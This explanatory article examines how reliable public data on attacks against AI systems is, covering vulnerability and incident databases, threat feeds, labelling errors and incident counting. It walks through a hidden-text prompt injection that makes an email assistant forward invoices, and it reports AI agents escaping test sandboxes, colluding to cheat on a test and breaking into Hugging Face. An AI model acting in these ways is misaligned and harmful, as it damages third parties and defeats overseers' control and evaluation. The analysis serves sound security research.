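# The reliability of public data on attacks against AI systems

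## The public sources of AI security data

Public data on attacks against AI systems comes from databases of software flaws, databases of AI incidents, catalogues of attack techniques, collections of attack prompts, lists of malicious model files, and companies' reports on the misuse of their own products. Security teams, toolmakers and researchers rely on these sources because a single organisation sees only a small part of what attackers do. They did not witness the recorded events themselves, so a wrong or missing record can misdirect their work.

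In computer security, defenders try to turn such data into *threat intelligence*, which is checked information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use that defenders can act on. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes it from threat information, which is anything that might help an organisation protect itself or notice an attacker. Information becomes intelligence when someone has combined, analysed or interpreted it enough to support a decision. For example, an internet (IP) address in a server log is information, but it becomes intelligence when accompanied by a note that it belongs to a server that collected stolen passwords last week.

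Defenders can use data on known malicious files to scan a model before running it. Many organisations download models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and some model files can run hidden code as soon as a program opens them. A scanner computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compares it with the hashes of known malicious files. Changing one byte of a file completely changes an ordinary hash, so *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review from the telecoms company Orange, also discusses similarity hashes, which are similar for similar files.

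Another use is in detection rules, which make a monitoring tool raise an alarm when it detects a certain pattern, such as a connection to a listed server or text that resembles a known attack prompt. Johnson and colleagues cite a motto for this kind of sharing, in which "one organization's detection" becomes "another's prevention".

Intelligence also helps companies decide what to fix first. A company that checks its software against a vulnerability database may find hundreds of known flaws and have time to fix twenty. Severity scores help it choose, as does evidence that attackers have already used a flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of exploited flaws, which held 1,754 entries on 21 October 2026, according to the trade-press explainer *CVE* (Rijo, 2026). Under a June 2026 directive, US federal civilian agencies consider whether a flaw is on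 that list when they rank repairs, along with how exposed the system is, how easily an attacker can automate the attack and how much damage would follow. The same data also informs slower decisions, such as whether an AI assistant should be able to send email without a person's approval.

### What a source can record

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a product that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm, though databases differ on the exact definition. An *attack technique* is a general method of attack, described separately from any single event.

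An *attack prompt* is the text that an attacker gives to a language model or leaves where the model will read it. Most public collections focus on two kinds. *Prompt injection* is text that makes an AI application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. A *jailbreak* is text that makes a model produce output it was trained to refuse. The two overlap in practice, and some datasets mix them.

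An *indicator of compromise* is a trace of an attack that a tool can search for, such as a file hash, an IP address, a web domain or the subject line of a malicious email. Indicators are the most specific of these records and usually go out of date fastest, since an attacker can rent a new server in minutes.

### One attack and its records

Suppose a small accounting firm gives its staff an AI assistant that can read their email and send replies. An attacker emails one of the accountants. Below the visible message, the attacker adds a sentence in white text on a white background, asking the assistant to forward the latest client invoices to an outside address. When the accountant asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the hidden sentence, treats it as an instruction and forwards four invoices. The attacker reissues them with a different bank account number, and one client pays.

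A vulnerability database would describe the weakness, giving the assistant's name, the affected versions, a short explanation that the product obeys instructions in incoming mail, a severity score and a link to the maker's notice. It would not mention the accounting firm or the lost money. If the fault lay in an open-source package, perhaps the one that turns each email into plain text for the model, a database of package advisories would also list the package's name and the range of faulty versions, so a programmer's tools could flag those versions automatically.

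The entry in an incident database would be almost the reverse. It would give the date, the firm, the client who lost money, the assistant and links to press coverage, but it might well lack a version number. The entry would exist only if a journalist or a volunteer had heard of the theft.

The attack adds little to a catalogue of techniques, because planting instructions in content that a model will read is already a familiar method. At most, the catalogue might gain a case study that lists the attacker's steps in order. A prompt dataset would include only the hidden sentence and a label, such as 1 for "injection", without the sender or the victim. A list of indicators would include the attacker's email address, the mailbox that received the invoices, and the server behind it. Lists of malicious models would not include the attack, since nobody tampered with a model. Some months later, the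 assistant's maker might search its own logs, find the same hidden sentence in mail to forty other firms, and describe the attacks in a threat report.

### The main sources

The vulnerability databases are the oldest of these sources, and most build on one list, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The non-profit MITRE Corporation launched CVE in 1999 with 321 entries and still runs it under contract to CISA. Before CVE, Rijo writes, the same flaw could circulate under a dozen names. A *CVE record* gives one vulnerability a standard identifier, which does not indicate how serious the flaw is.

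A CVE record begins when a researcher reports a flaw to the product's maker or to another *numbering authority*, an organisation authorised to issue identifiers within a defined scope. The authority reserves an identifier, often weeks before the flaw becomes public. Once a repair or workaround exists, it publishes the record with a description, the affected products and versions, and references. By August 2026 there were more than 530 numbering authorities, most of them software makers that number the flaws in their own products. MITRE handles flaws that no other authority covers, and both suppliers and outside finders can use the CVE Program's request form.

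Other organisations then *enrich* the bare record by adding a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a weakness type from a standard list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and product names that scanners can match against installed software. For most of CVE's history, NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) did most of this work and aimed to enrich every record. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and a backlog remained even though staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) has listed every CVE record but scheduled prompt enrichment only for those that meet its priority criteria. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority has already given one. An NVD entry may therefore contain NIST's own analysis or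 mostly what the numbering authority wrote. Since June 2026, entries have also included the numbering authority's list of affected products and a prioritisation rating from CISA, according to the news log on NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page.

CVE is growing so fast that totals go out of date within months. Vectra AI's *CVE explained*, a security vendor's guide, gives a total of more than 308,000 entries in a passage on the records of 2025. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a research group's tracker, add up to 109,348 more records between January and 5 December 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. Adding the 2026 records to Vectra AI's total gives roughly 417,000.

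More vulnerability records do not necessarily mean that software has become less secure. Epoch AI notes that the jump coincided with the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. The vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin found that publications from January to April were 46% above a forecast made in February. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) attributed nearly all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their output. Numbering practices alone can also change the totals. The Linux project became a numbering authority in February 2024 and began issuing identifiers for thousands of bug fixes that it had carried over into older versions.

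The sources devoted to AI are far smaller. The figures below for AVID, the AI Incident Database, the prompt datasets and the malicious models come from Krawczyk and colleagues. A dash marks a source with no dated count.

| Source | Who runs it | What one record is | Who submits | Who checks | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | MITRE, under contract to CISA | One flaw in a product, with its identifier | Numbering authorities, acting on reports from finders | The authority that issues the record | About 417,000 records (5 December 2026) |
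| NVD | NIST | A CVE record, with or without enrichment | Entries arrive from the CVE list | NIST analysts, for priority records | All CVE records; nearly 42,000 enriched in 2025 |
| GitHub Security Advisories | GitHub | A notice about one flaw, usually in an open-source package | Project maintainers and other finders | Maintainers; GitHub staff for reviewed advisories | – |
| OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) | Google | An advisory in a common format, with exact package versions | Other advisory databases, GitHub's among them | The database of origin | – |
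| AVID (AI Vulnerability Database) | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | A weakness in an AI system, or a report of one example | Outside contributors | The Alliance | 40 vulnerabilities, 10 reports (March 2026) |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Responsible AI Collaborative | An alleged harm or near-harm, with the reports about it | Anyone | The database's editors | 1,366 incidents, 5,499 reports (March 2026) |
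| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states | An incident or hazard drawn from news articles | Software that collects news | Mostly software | – |
| AIAAIC | An independent initiative of the same name | An incident or controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation | Volunteers and the public | Its editors | – |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | An attack technique, or a case study | MITRE and outside contributors | MITRE | – |
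| OWASP lists | OWASP, a software security foundation | A class of risk, with advice on controls | Volunteer experts | The volunteers on each project | Ten entries in each "Top 10" |
| Public prompt datasets | Companies, researchers and private persons | One prompt, often with a label | The dataset's makers, or players in hacking contests | The dataset's makers | From 199 to about 602,000 prompts each |
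| Lists of malicious models | Security companies | A file hash, repository name or IP address | The company's analysts | The company | Published examples: four files in one list, nine models in another |
| Company threat reports | AI developers and security companies | A described case, or a statistic | The company's staff | The company | – |

The last column uses different units for different sources, so its figures are not directly comparable. A single AIID incident may include dozens of news reports, so that database has separate totals for incidents and reports. AVID also has two totals, one for "vulnerabilities", which are general weaknesses, and one for "reports", which document particular examples of them. HackAPrompt, the largest prompt dataset in the review, has about 602,000 unlabeled entries from one source. One of the smallest, from the company deepset, has 662 entries in English,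 German and French.

### Security data and records of social harm

Security specialists built most of the sources in the table for other security specialists. CVE, the NVD, GitHub's advisories, OSV, ATLAS, the OWASP lists, the prompt collections and the lists of malicious models all concern what attackers have done or could do. Company threat reports do too, although they often cover attacks that use AI as well as attacks on AI.

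AIID, AIM and AIAAIC grew out of a different concern, the effect of AI on people and society. AIID's cases include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that contributed to a sudden market crash, and a face recognition system that contributed to the arrest of the wrong person. Such cases can be recorded even if there was no attacker. Under the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, one scheme for classifying AIID's entries, an event counts as an AI harm only if it has four elements: someone who suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Annotators can also record an attacker's intent, but only in optional fields that they fill in for some incidents.

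*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) used annotated cases from the AIAAIC database to assess which kinds of harm most urgently need attention, and identified political and physical harms. That assessment doesn't depend on whether a deepfake came from a hacked system or from one working as designed, but a security team needs to know this to choose what to repair.

A CVE record has to name a product, but nobody has to have been harmed, so a flaw that a researcher found in a laboratory can have a record while a fatal crash has none.

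AVID, a vulnerability database, covers both security problems and other faults in AI systems. Its taxonomy has branches for security, which includes data poisoning and model theft, and for ethics and performance. One report from 2025 describes a small language model that rates the sentiment of text. The model gave biased scores to a neutral sentence about the country where a film crew had worked, and the report lists this under discrimination and group fairness. The fault can appear without an attack, but a tool that imports all of AVID will import this report along with those on attacks.

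## How the quality of security data is measured

Suppose 1,000 malicious model files are in circulation and a security company publishes a list of 100 files, of which 80 are malicious. The list's *coverage* is the share of all real cases that it contains, here 8%. Its *precision* is the share of its entries that are real cases, here 80%. The company could raise coverage by adding every file that looks odd, but this would also add harmless files and lower precision.

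*Recall* is similar to coverage but applies to the labels inside a dataset. If an incident database holds 50 prompt injection cases and its editors tagged 40 of them, the tag has a recall of 80%. A better search of the database would find the ten untagged cases. The database might still contain only 1% of the prompt injections that took place, in which case no search of it would find the other 4,950.

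Writers on threat intelligence use terms such as "accuracy" loosely. *Quality Dimensions for Automatic Assessment of Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Data* (Venčkauskas, Jusas and Barisas, 2025) reviews one method that defined accuracy as the number of entries that other lists confirmed. That measure would count a false entry that three companies copied from one another, but leave out a true entry that only one company noticed.

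### Checking threat feeds against outside evidence

Nobody has a complete list of everything malicious on the internet, so measuring coverage or precision requires an outside reference. Li, Dunn and colleagues developed a way to measure these for threat feeds, which are lists of indicators that a publisher keeps updating, in *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019). They collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes, some public and some paid, between December 2017 and July 2018.

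Their reference for coverage was a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Few people have a reason to contact such addresses, so much of the traffic they receive comes from machines scanning the internet for weak targets. Over three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The scan feeds together listed 425,286 addresses, including 363,799 that the telescope had recorded, so they covered under 2% of its total. They covered only about 10% of the heavier scanners, those that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

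Li and colleagues could not investigate every listed address to measure precision, so they looked for entries that should not have been listed, such as unreachable addresses and the addresses of popular websites. This gives only an upper limit: if 2% of entries are certainly wrong, precision is at most 98% and may be far lower. One malware feed included an address of GitHub and another an address of Dropbox, so a company that automatically blocked everything on those feeds would have cut its staff off from both services. Whether an entry is an error also depends on the list's purpose. In a paid spam feed, 78% of the addresses were unreachable, but the publisher had probably listed them on purpose, because some spam lists include address ranges that criminals own but do not currently use.

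The reference that data is checked against can also be wrong. VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners on a file, had records of about half the hashes in a sample from Facebook's malware feed, but none of its scanners flagged them. Those hashes may have been mistakes, or they may equally have come from attacks on Facebook's users that ordinary antivirus companies had never seen. The test could not distinguish between these explanations.

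*Timeliness* is the delay between an event and its appearance in a source. Since the start of an attack is usually unknown, researchers often measure the delay from when the first source listed it. The typical scan feed had a median delay of one to three days after the telescope's first detection, and the slowest took almost nine. A record that arrives promptly can still become outdated. The hash of a malicious file stays valid, but an IP address may pass to an innocent customer. Li and colleagues had to assume that addresses stayed valid for 30 days when feeds gave no expiry date.

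Later work has added faster sources. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that gathers indicators from social media. Of the 1,126 indicators that also appeared in six public feeds, the system found 18.7% before the feeds did. This comparison covers only indicators that both eventually listed, so it can't show whether a post about an address that no feed ever lists is an early warning or a mistake.

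### Overlap and independence

Most entries appeared in only one feed: 73% of scanning addresses, 88% of addresses that tried to guess passwords, and more than 97% in the other four categories. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) asked whether expensive feeds were any different. They compared two leading vendors' indicators for 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they tracked. Subscriptions in this market cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The average overlap was 2.5% for file hashes, 2.8% for IP addresses and 4.0% for web domains. When both vendors listed an indicator, the later one listed it more than a month after the earlier one on average, though this figure is based on only 44 shared indicators.

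Bouwman and colleagues took the low overlap as a sign of poor coverage, since each vendor had missed nearly everything the other had found. Their 14 interviews with users of paid intelligence suggested that poor coverage did not greatly bother customers. They wanted their analysts to waste little time on false alarms, and small, selective feeds suited them even if those feeds missed more.

A later study of free sources, *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026), cites the same percentages as evidence that paid feeds add little coverage. That reading seems backwards. If two feeds share 4% of their entries, a customer who already has one will find the second almost entirely new. Overlap doesn't measure whether the new entries are correct or relevant to that customer.

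Overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the sources are *independent*, meaning that a case's presence in one doesn't change the likelihood of its presence in the other. In the 2019 study, 93% of the addresses in a small feed, Dangerrulez Brute, also appeared in a much larger one, Badips SSH. Li and colleagues found that 88% of the shared addresses had appeared in Badips SSH first. The larger feed had therefore not copied most of them from the smaller, but the smaller could have copied from the larger, or both could have recorded attacks from the same attackers.

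### Estimating what no list contains

The overlap between two independent lists can be used to estimate how many items both have missed. Biologists use this method to count fish by tagging a first catch, releasing it, and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions its use in estimating the number of faults in a large program.

Say that one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 are in both. The first database contains 20 of the second's 80 incidents, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, and it has 100, there must be about 400:

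estimated total = size of list A × size of list B / number in both = 100 × 80 / 20 = 400

The two databases hold 160 different incidents between them, so about 240 are in neither.

Now suppose that both databases take many of their cases from the same newspaper. The overlap then grows even if the number of incidents stays the same. With 50 shared cases instead of 20, the formula gives a total of 160. The databases together now hold 130 different incidents, so only 30 seem to be missing, although the true total may still be 400. If the lists were identical, no incidents would seem to be missing.

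The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Even if neither copies the other, both depend on the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A failure at a small firm in a country with little technology reporting is unlikely to appear in either database.

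Other faults raise the estimate. Two sources that cover different customers or regions will share few cases even if each works well, which is one reason not to apply the formula to the two paid feeds. Wrong entries also raise the estimate, because an invented case in one list rarely has a match in the other. Failed matches do the same, because counting one attacker as two shrinks the overlap. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), which compares attacker groups across public knowledge bases, had to reconcile inconsistent names for the same groups, and some of its matches may be wrong.

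The formula gives an estimate of about 24 million scanners from the telescope's 20.7 million addresses and the feeds' 425,286. Heavy scanners were more likely to appear in both the telescope and the feeds, which pushes the estimate down. But about 15% of the feeds' addresses never appeared in the telescope, and if some of those were not scanners, they push the estimate up.

With three or more lists, statisticians can somewhat relax the assumption that the lists are independent, and the method remains in use. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate the number of deaths that none of them recorded. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the idea to incomplete logs of AI agents, so far with synthetic data, and sets six conditions for its use.

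### Agreement between labellers

Many records need a person's judgement, for instance on whether a prompt is an attack. Researchers commonly have two people label the same records separately and report how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who mostly give the common answer will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* takes that luck out:

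kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two reviewers agree on 90% of records, and each marks 90% as benign. By chance alone, both would say "benign" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of records and both would say "attack" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa is low because the reviewers often disagree about which records are attacks. Out of 100 records, they agree that 85 are benign, but they agree on only five of the 15 that at least one of them marks as an attack.

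Agreement can be better even when the percentage is lower, because the percentage includes agreement by chance. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, 2023) and Risse and colleagues (*Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, 2024) separately checked the same 70 pieces of code that a public dataset had labelled vulnerable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) later compared their judgements and found 77.1% agreement. Because both teams had used the two labels more evenly, chance agreement was only 48.9%, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.55.

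Agreement also depends on which records the labellers reviewed. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) report 96% agreement among three authors, but note that this covers only questions flagged by an earlier check. The figure does not show how well independent labellers would agree if they applied the same scheme from scratch.

### Consistent labels and correct labels

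People can agree closely on labels that are wrong, since two people with the same faulty instructions will make the same mistakes. An automatic labelling rule can be even more consistent than people and just as wrong. The clearest evidence comes from Croft and colleagues, who examined four datasets used to train and test programs that detect vulnerable code. Each record is a function, a named block of code, labelled as vulnerable or not.

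Two of the researchers read 70 randomly chosen "vulnerable" functions from each dataset, along with the fix or warning behind each label, and judged whether the function was relevant to the reported flaw. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.627, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They also searched automatically for identical functions with opposite labels, which show inconsistency, and for near-copies with the same label, which show repetition.

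| Dataset | Source of the labels | "Vulnerable" labels judged correct | Records free of conflicting copies | Records free of near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Repairs linked from vulnerability records | 54% | 99.9% | 83% |
| Devign | Repairs in project histories, partly checked by hand | 80% | 99.1% | 90% |
| D2A | Warnings from automatic code checkers | 29% | 53% | 2% |
| Juliet | Programs written to contain a known flaw | 100% | 75% | 16% |

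In the three datasets of real code, between 20% and 71% of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points because the samples were small.

The labels in the Big-Vul dataset are consistent but inaccurate. Big-Vul labels every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, but programmers often change unrelated code in the same fix. In one case that Zhang and Chen traced, a fix to the compression program zstd changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four as vulnerable. Only one contained the flaw. In the other three, the programmers had only added lines that print debugging messages.

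All 70 labels sampled from Juliet were correct, because each program was written to contain the labelled flaw. But most of Juliet's records are near-copies of others, and earlier research that Nong and colleagues review found artificial flaws easier to detect than real ones. Detectors that ranked high on one test suite could rank low on another. A good score on such data is therefore poor evidence that a detector will work on real software.

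Duplicate code can inflate a score on real code too. D2A contains so many copies that the same function often appeared in both the training and test data. When Croft and colleagues removed this overlap, the share of vulnerable functions that a detector found dropped from 63% to 5%.

Later studies confirmed that label errors were common but gave very different rates, largely because they defined a correct label differently. *DiverseVul* (2023) puts Big-Vul's accuracy at 25%. It counts a label as wrong if the flaw spans several functions and cannot be recognised from the labelled one alone, whereas Croft's team had accepted such labels. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which used a similarly strict definition, found that 24% of "vulnerable" labels were correct in a dataset derived from Devign. Croft's team had found 80% correct in Devign itself.

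Zhang and Chen checked labels by experiment rather than by reading code. An AI agent rebuilt old versions of each program, tried to trigger the flaw, and repeated the attempt on the repaired version. Of 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in three datasets, it confirmed 57%, rejected 19% and left most of the rest undecided. Human experts who did not know the agent's verdicts agreed with at least 90% of those they sampled. For Big-Vul, the agent rejected slightly more labels than it confirmed, which fits Croft's estimate reasonably well. One detector's precision on Big-Vul fell from 91% to 47% when the researchers used the corrected labels.

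Software that looks for label errors usually trains a model on the existing labels and flags records where the model's prediction differs from the label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled documents, shows that this method can fail when errors are frequent and follow a pattern, because the model learns the pattern and predicts the wrong labels with high confidence.

### How wrong labels distort a false alarm rate

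*Label noise*, the presence of wrong labels in a dataset, can also make a good detector look bad. Imagine a prompt injection detector that truly flags 1% of benign prompts and 90% of attacks. Its developer tests it on 1,000 prompts labelled benign, but 50 of them, or 5%, are really attacks that the dataset's makers overlooked. The detector flags 9.5 of the 950 benign prompts on average and 45 of the 50 attacks. The developer counts all 54.5 as false alarms and reports a rate of 5.45%:

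measured false alarm rate = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90% = 5.45%

Over four-fifths of the supposed false alarms are correct detections, so the reported false-alarm rate is more than five times the true one. A researcher with a good estimate of how many labels are wrong can correct the rate.

Even a correct false alarm rate isn't enough to predict what share of alarms will be real, because that share also depends on how common attacks are (the *base rate*). Suppose the same detector checks a million prompts and one in 10,000 is an attack. It catches 90 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign prompts, or 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, a precision of 0.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, its precision would be about 99%. Readers therefore need to know the mix of prompts to interpret a precision figure.

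### Provenance

*Provenance* is the traceable origin of a record, back to whoever observed the event or tested the flaw. Services that combine many feeds often lose it, as Li and colleagues found when they tried to learn how the feeds they studied had gathered data. Without it, a user can't tell whether four matching entries are four observations or four copies of one. Venčkauskas and colleagues report that an earlier research team asked 30 European specialists which qualities of threat intelligence the literature had overlooked, and provenance was one of the two the specialists added.

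Research on data quality also contains copying errors. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) cites Croft's work as finding that 20% to 71% of the labels in real-world datasets were accurate, but those were the shares that were inaccurate. Nong and colleagues write that Croft's team audited five datasets, but it audited four. Both papers name their source, so readers can look it up and correct the errors.

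## What an incident count counts

Around mid-2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that had not yet harmed anyone. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues give these totals in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. AIM scans far more news articles, but it also splits events that AIID would keep together, so its larger figure does not necessarily mean that it covers six times as many harmful events.

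### How an article becomes a record

The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from the public and encourages them even from people who doubt that an event qualifies. But just 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%) of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted. Most of them submit articles they happen to read, though some run keyword searches or use translation software to find cases in other languages. The earliest records came from an even narrower search. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant started from links that two earlier collectors had assembled, ran related Google searches and opened promising results from the first three pages.

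Editors then classify each submission using the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). AIID defines an *incident* as alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. To judge the system's part, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

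A *report* is a source document about an incident. An *issue* is a harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected. The AI Incident Database gives the example of an unexploited vulnerability. A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Editors group it under the first incident instead of listing it separately.

In the earlier example of the accounting firm, the assistant's weakness alone would count as an issue. The forwarded invoices would make it an incident, and a newspaper article and the client's lawsuit would be two reports on it. If the firm's mail filter had stopped the invoices from leaving, editors could still have recorded a near harm, because the filter was not part of the assistant. They usually would not if the assistant's own safeguard had worked as designed. If the same attack had succeeded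 at forty other firms, AIID might list between one and 41 incidents. Editors can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, list the other thefts as variants, or give each theft its own record if it has details that users would want to find.

At AIM, software does nearly all of this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those on the same occurrence into an "event". AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its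 three articles are classified as hazards.

Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles. To find duplicates, AIM picks the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any of them belongs with it. AIM adds new articles to a record for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The OECD puts AIM's output at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage of its account and 30 in another.

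AIM also defines an incident differently from AIID. An AIM incident has to lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is a hazard. A near miss that AIID would count as an incident could therefore be a hazard in AIM.

AIAAIC has the broadest scope of the three. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The public can submit cases through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check them against the project's criteria. AIAAIC asks especially for cases with demonstrable harm, but also for those where secrecy about a system contributed to a public backlash. An entry may therefore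 describe a dispute where nobody has shown any harm. Entries can also be hard to match with those in AIID, because AIAAIC gives only a year while AIID gives a start and end date, according to a comparison of the databases' fields in *Why We Need to Know More* (2022).

### One break-in, counted several ways

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) points out that general definitions leave many practical decisions to editors. A case from July 2026 shows how much those decisions affect a count. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents running on them escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. An investigation by the independent evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research, summarised in Greenblatt (2026), found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an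 unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

This could count as one operation, as one break-in for each organisation affected, or as 700 incidents, one for each agent that misbehaved. The AI Incident Database (AIID) counts it once, as *Incident 1604* (2026), with 12 reports ranging from Hugging Face's first disclosure to a newspaper story about OpenAI employees who had warned of weak security. The editors' rules support a single record because the agents shared a developer, tools and a purpose. The break-in qualifies as an incident because the agents gained access to a real company's systems. If they had only cheated inside the test, editors would normally have left the event out.

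Atherton and McGregor would also allow a second, linked record for any part of a campaign with its own victim and consequences. The agents compromised a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and AIID has attached a Reuters article about this to Incident 1604. But the record's field for harmed parties lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face, so a researcher who counted victims from it would miss the customer.

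AIM created at least ten records that describe the break-in or draw on it, dated between 20 July and 27 August. It classified nine as incidents and one as a hazard. The first, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), came a day before OpenAI said the agents were its own. Several more followed in the last week of July, including two on the same day. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, while OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July. A researcher who matched records by date would count these as two attacks. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists four more platforms as victims.

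AIM's four-day limit helps explain why the August records are separate, but the duplicate check should have merged those from late July. Some later records cover consequences of the break-in. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is about a pause in OpenAI's work, which AIID would file as a response to the original incident. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) wrongly combines separate events at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. AIID gives one of the Anthropic events its own record. In the only hazard record, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), the title contradicts the explanation that no harm has occurred.

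AIAAIC's stated scope would cover the break-in too, as an incident that harmed a company and as a controversy about OpenAI's oversight.

### From more records to more danger

A rising number of records shows that AI has become more dangerous only if several other things stayed the same between the two periods. The database must have caught the same share of harmful events, and its editors or software must have split and merged events in the same way. People must also have used AI about equally, unless "more dangerous" only means more harm in total. The events must have been about equally serious too, because a death and a false citation in a court filing each add one to the count.

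A simple formula shows how the first of these premises interacts with the amount of use:

number of records = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being recorded

*Exposure* here means the opportunity for harm, such as the number of times people use a system. Suppose people use an AI assistant a million times in one year and one use in 1,000 causes harm, which makes 1,000 harmful events. If a database records 2% of them, it gains 20 records. The next year, people use the assistant two million times, but only one use in 2,000 causes harm, so there are again 1,000 harmful events. The press has become more interested, and the database now records 6% of the events, or 60. The count has tripled (2 × ½ × 3 = 3), although total harm is the same and each use is half as risky. If the database also creates two records for each of these events, the count rises to 120.

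All of these quantities change in practice. AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, but *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes this to limited data collection, not a real decline. Reports about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, then rose steeply in 2023. Someone who trusted the raw count would conclude that AI became safer in 2022 and suddenly more dangerous in 2023. In November 2024, AIM replaced its older software for classifying news with language models, and the OECD has been relabelling earlier records to match. Until that work is complete, a graph that crosses this date compares counts made by two methods. Exposure has also grown very quickly. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected.

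The argument is much stronger where companies must report every event of a certain kind and also publish how much people use the product. Reports of crashes involving self-driving cars come closest, because US regulators require them and some companies publish the miles driven. Most attacks on AI systems have neither mandatory reporting nor published usage figures.

### Estimating harm and use separately

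Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to draw conclusions from incident data despite these gaps. They identify four problems with raw counts:

- Analysts define the events they are counting in different ways, so their results are not comparable.
- A count cannot separate a system that has become more harmful from one that more people use.
- Readers may take missing data as a sign that no harm occurred.
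- Absolute numbers are very sensitive to reporting bias.

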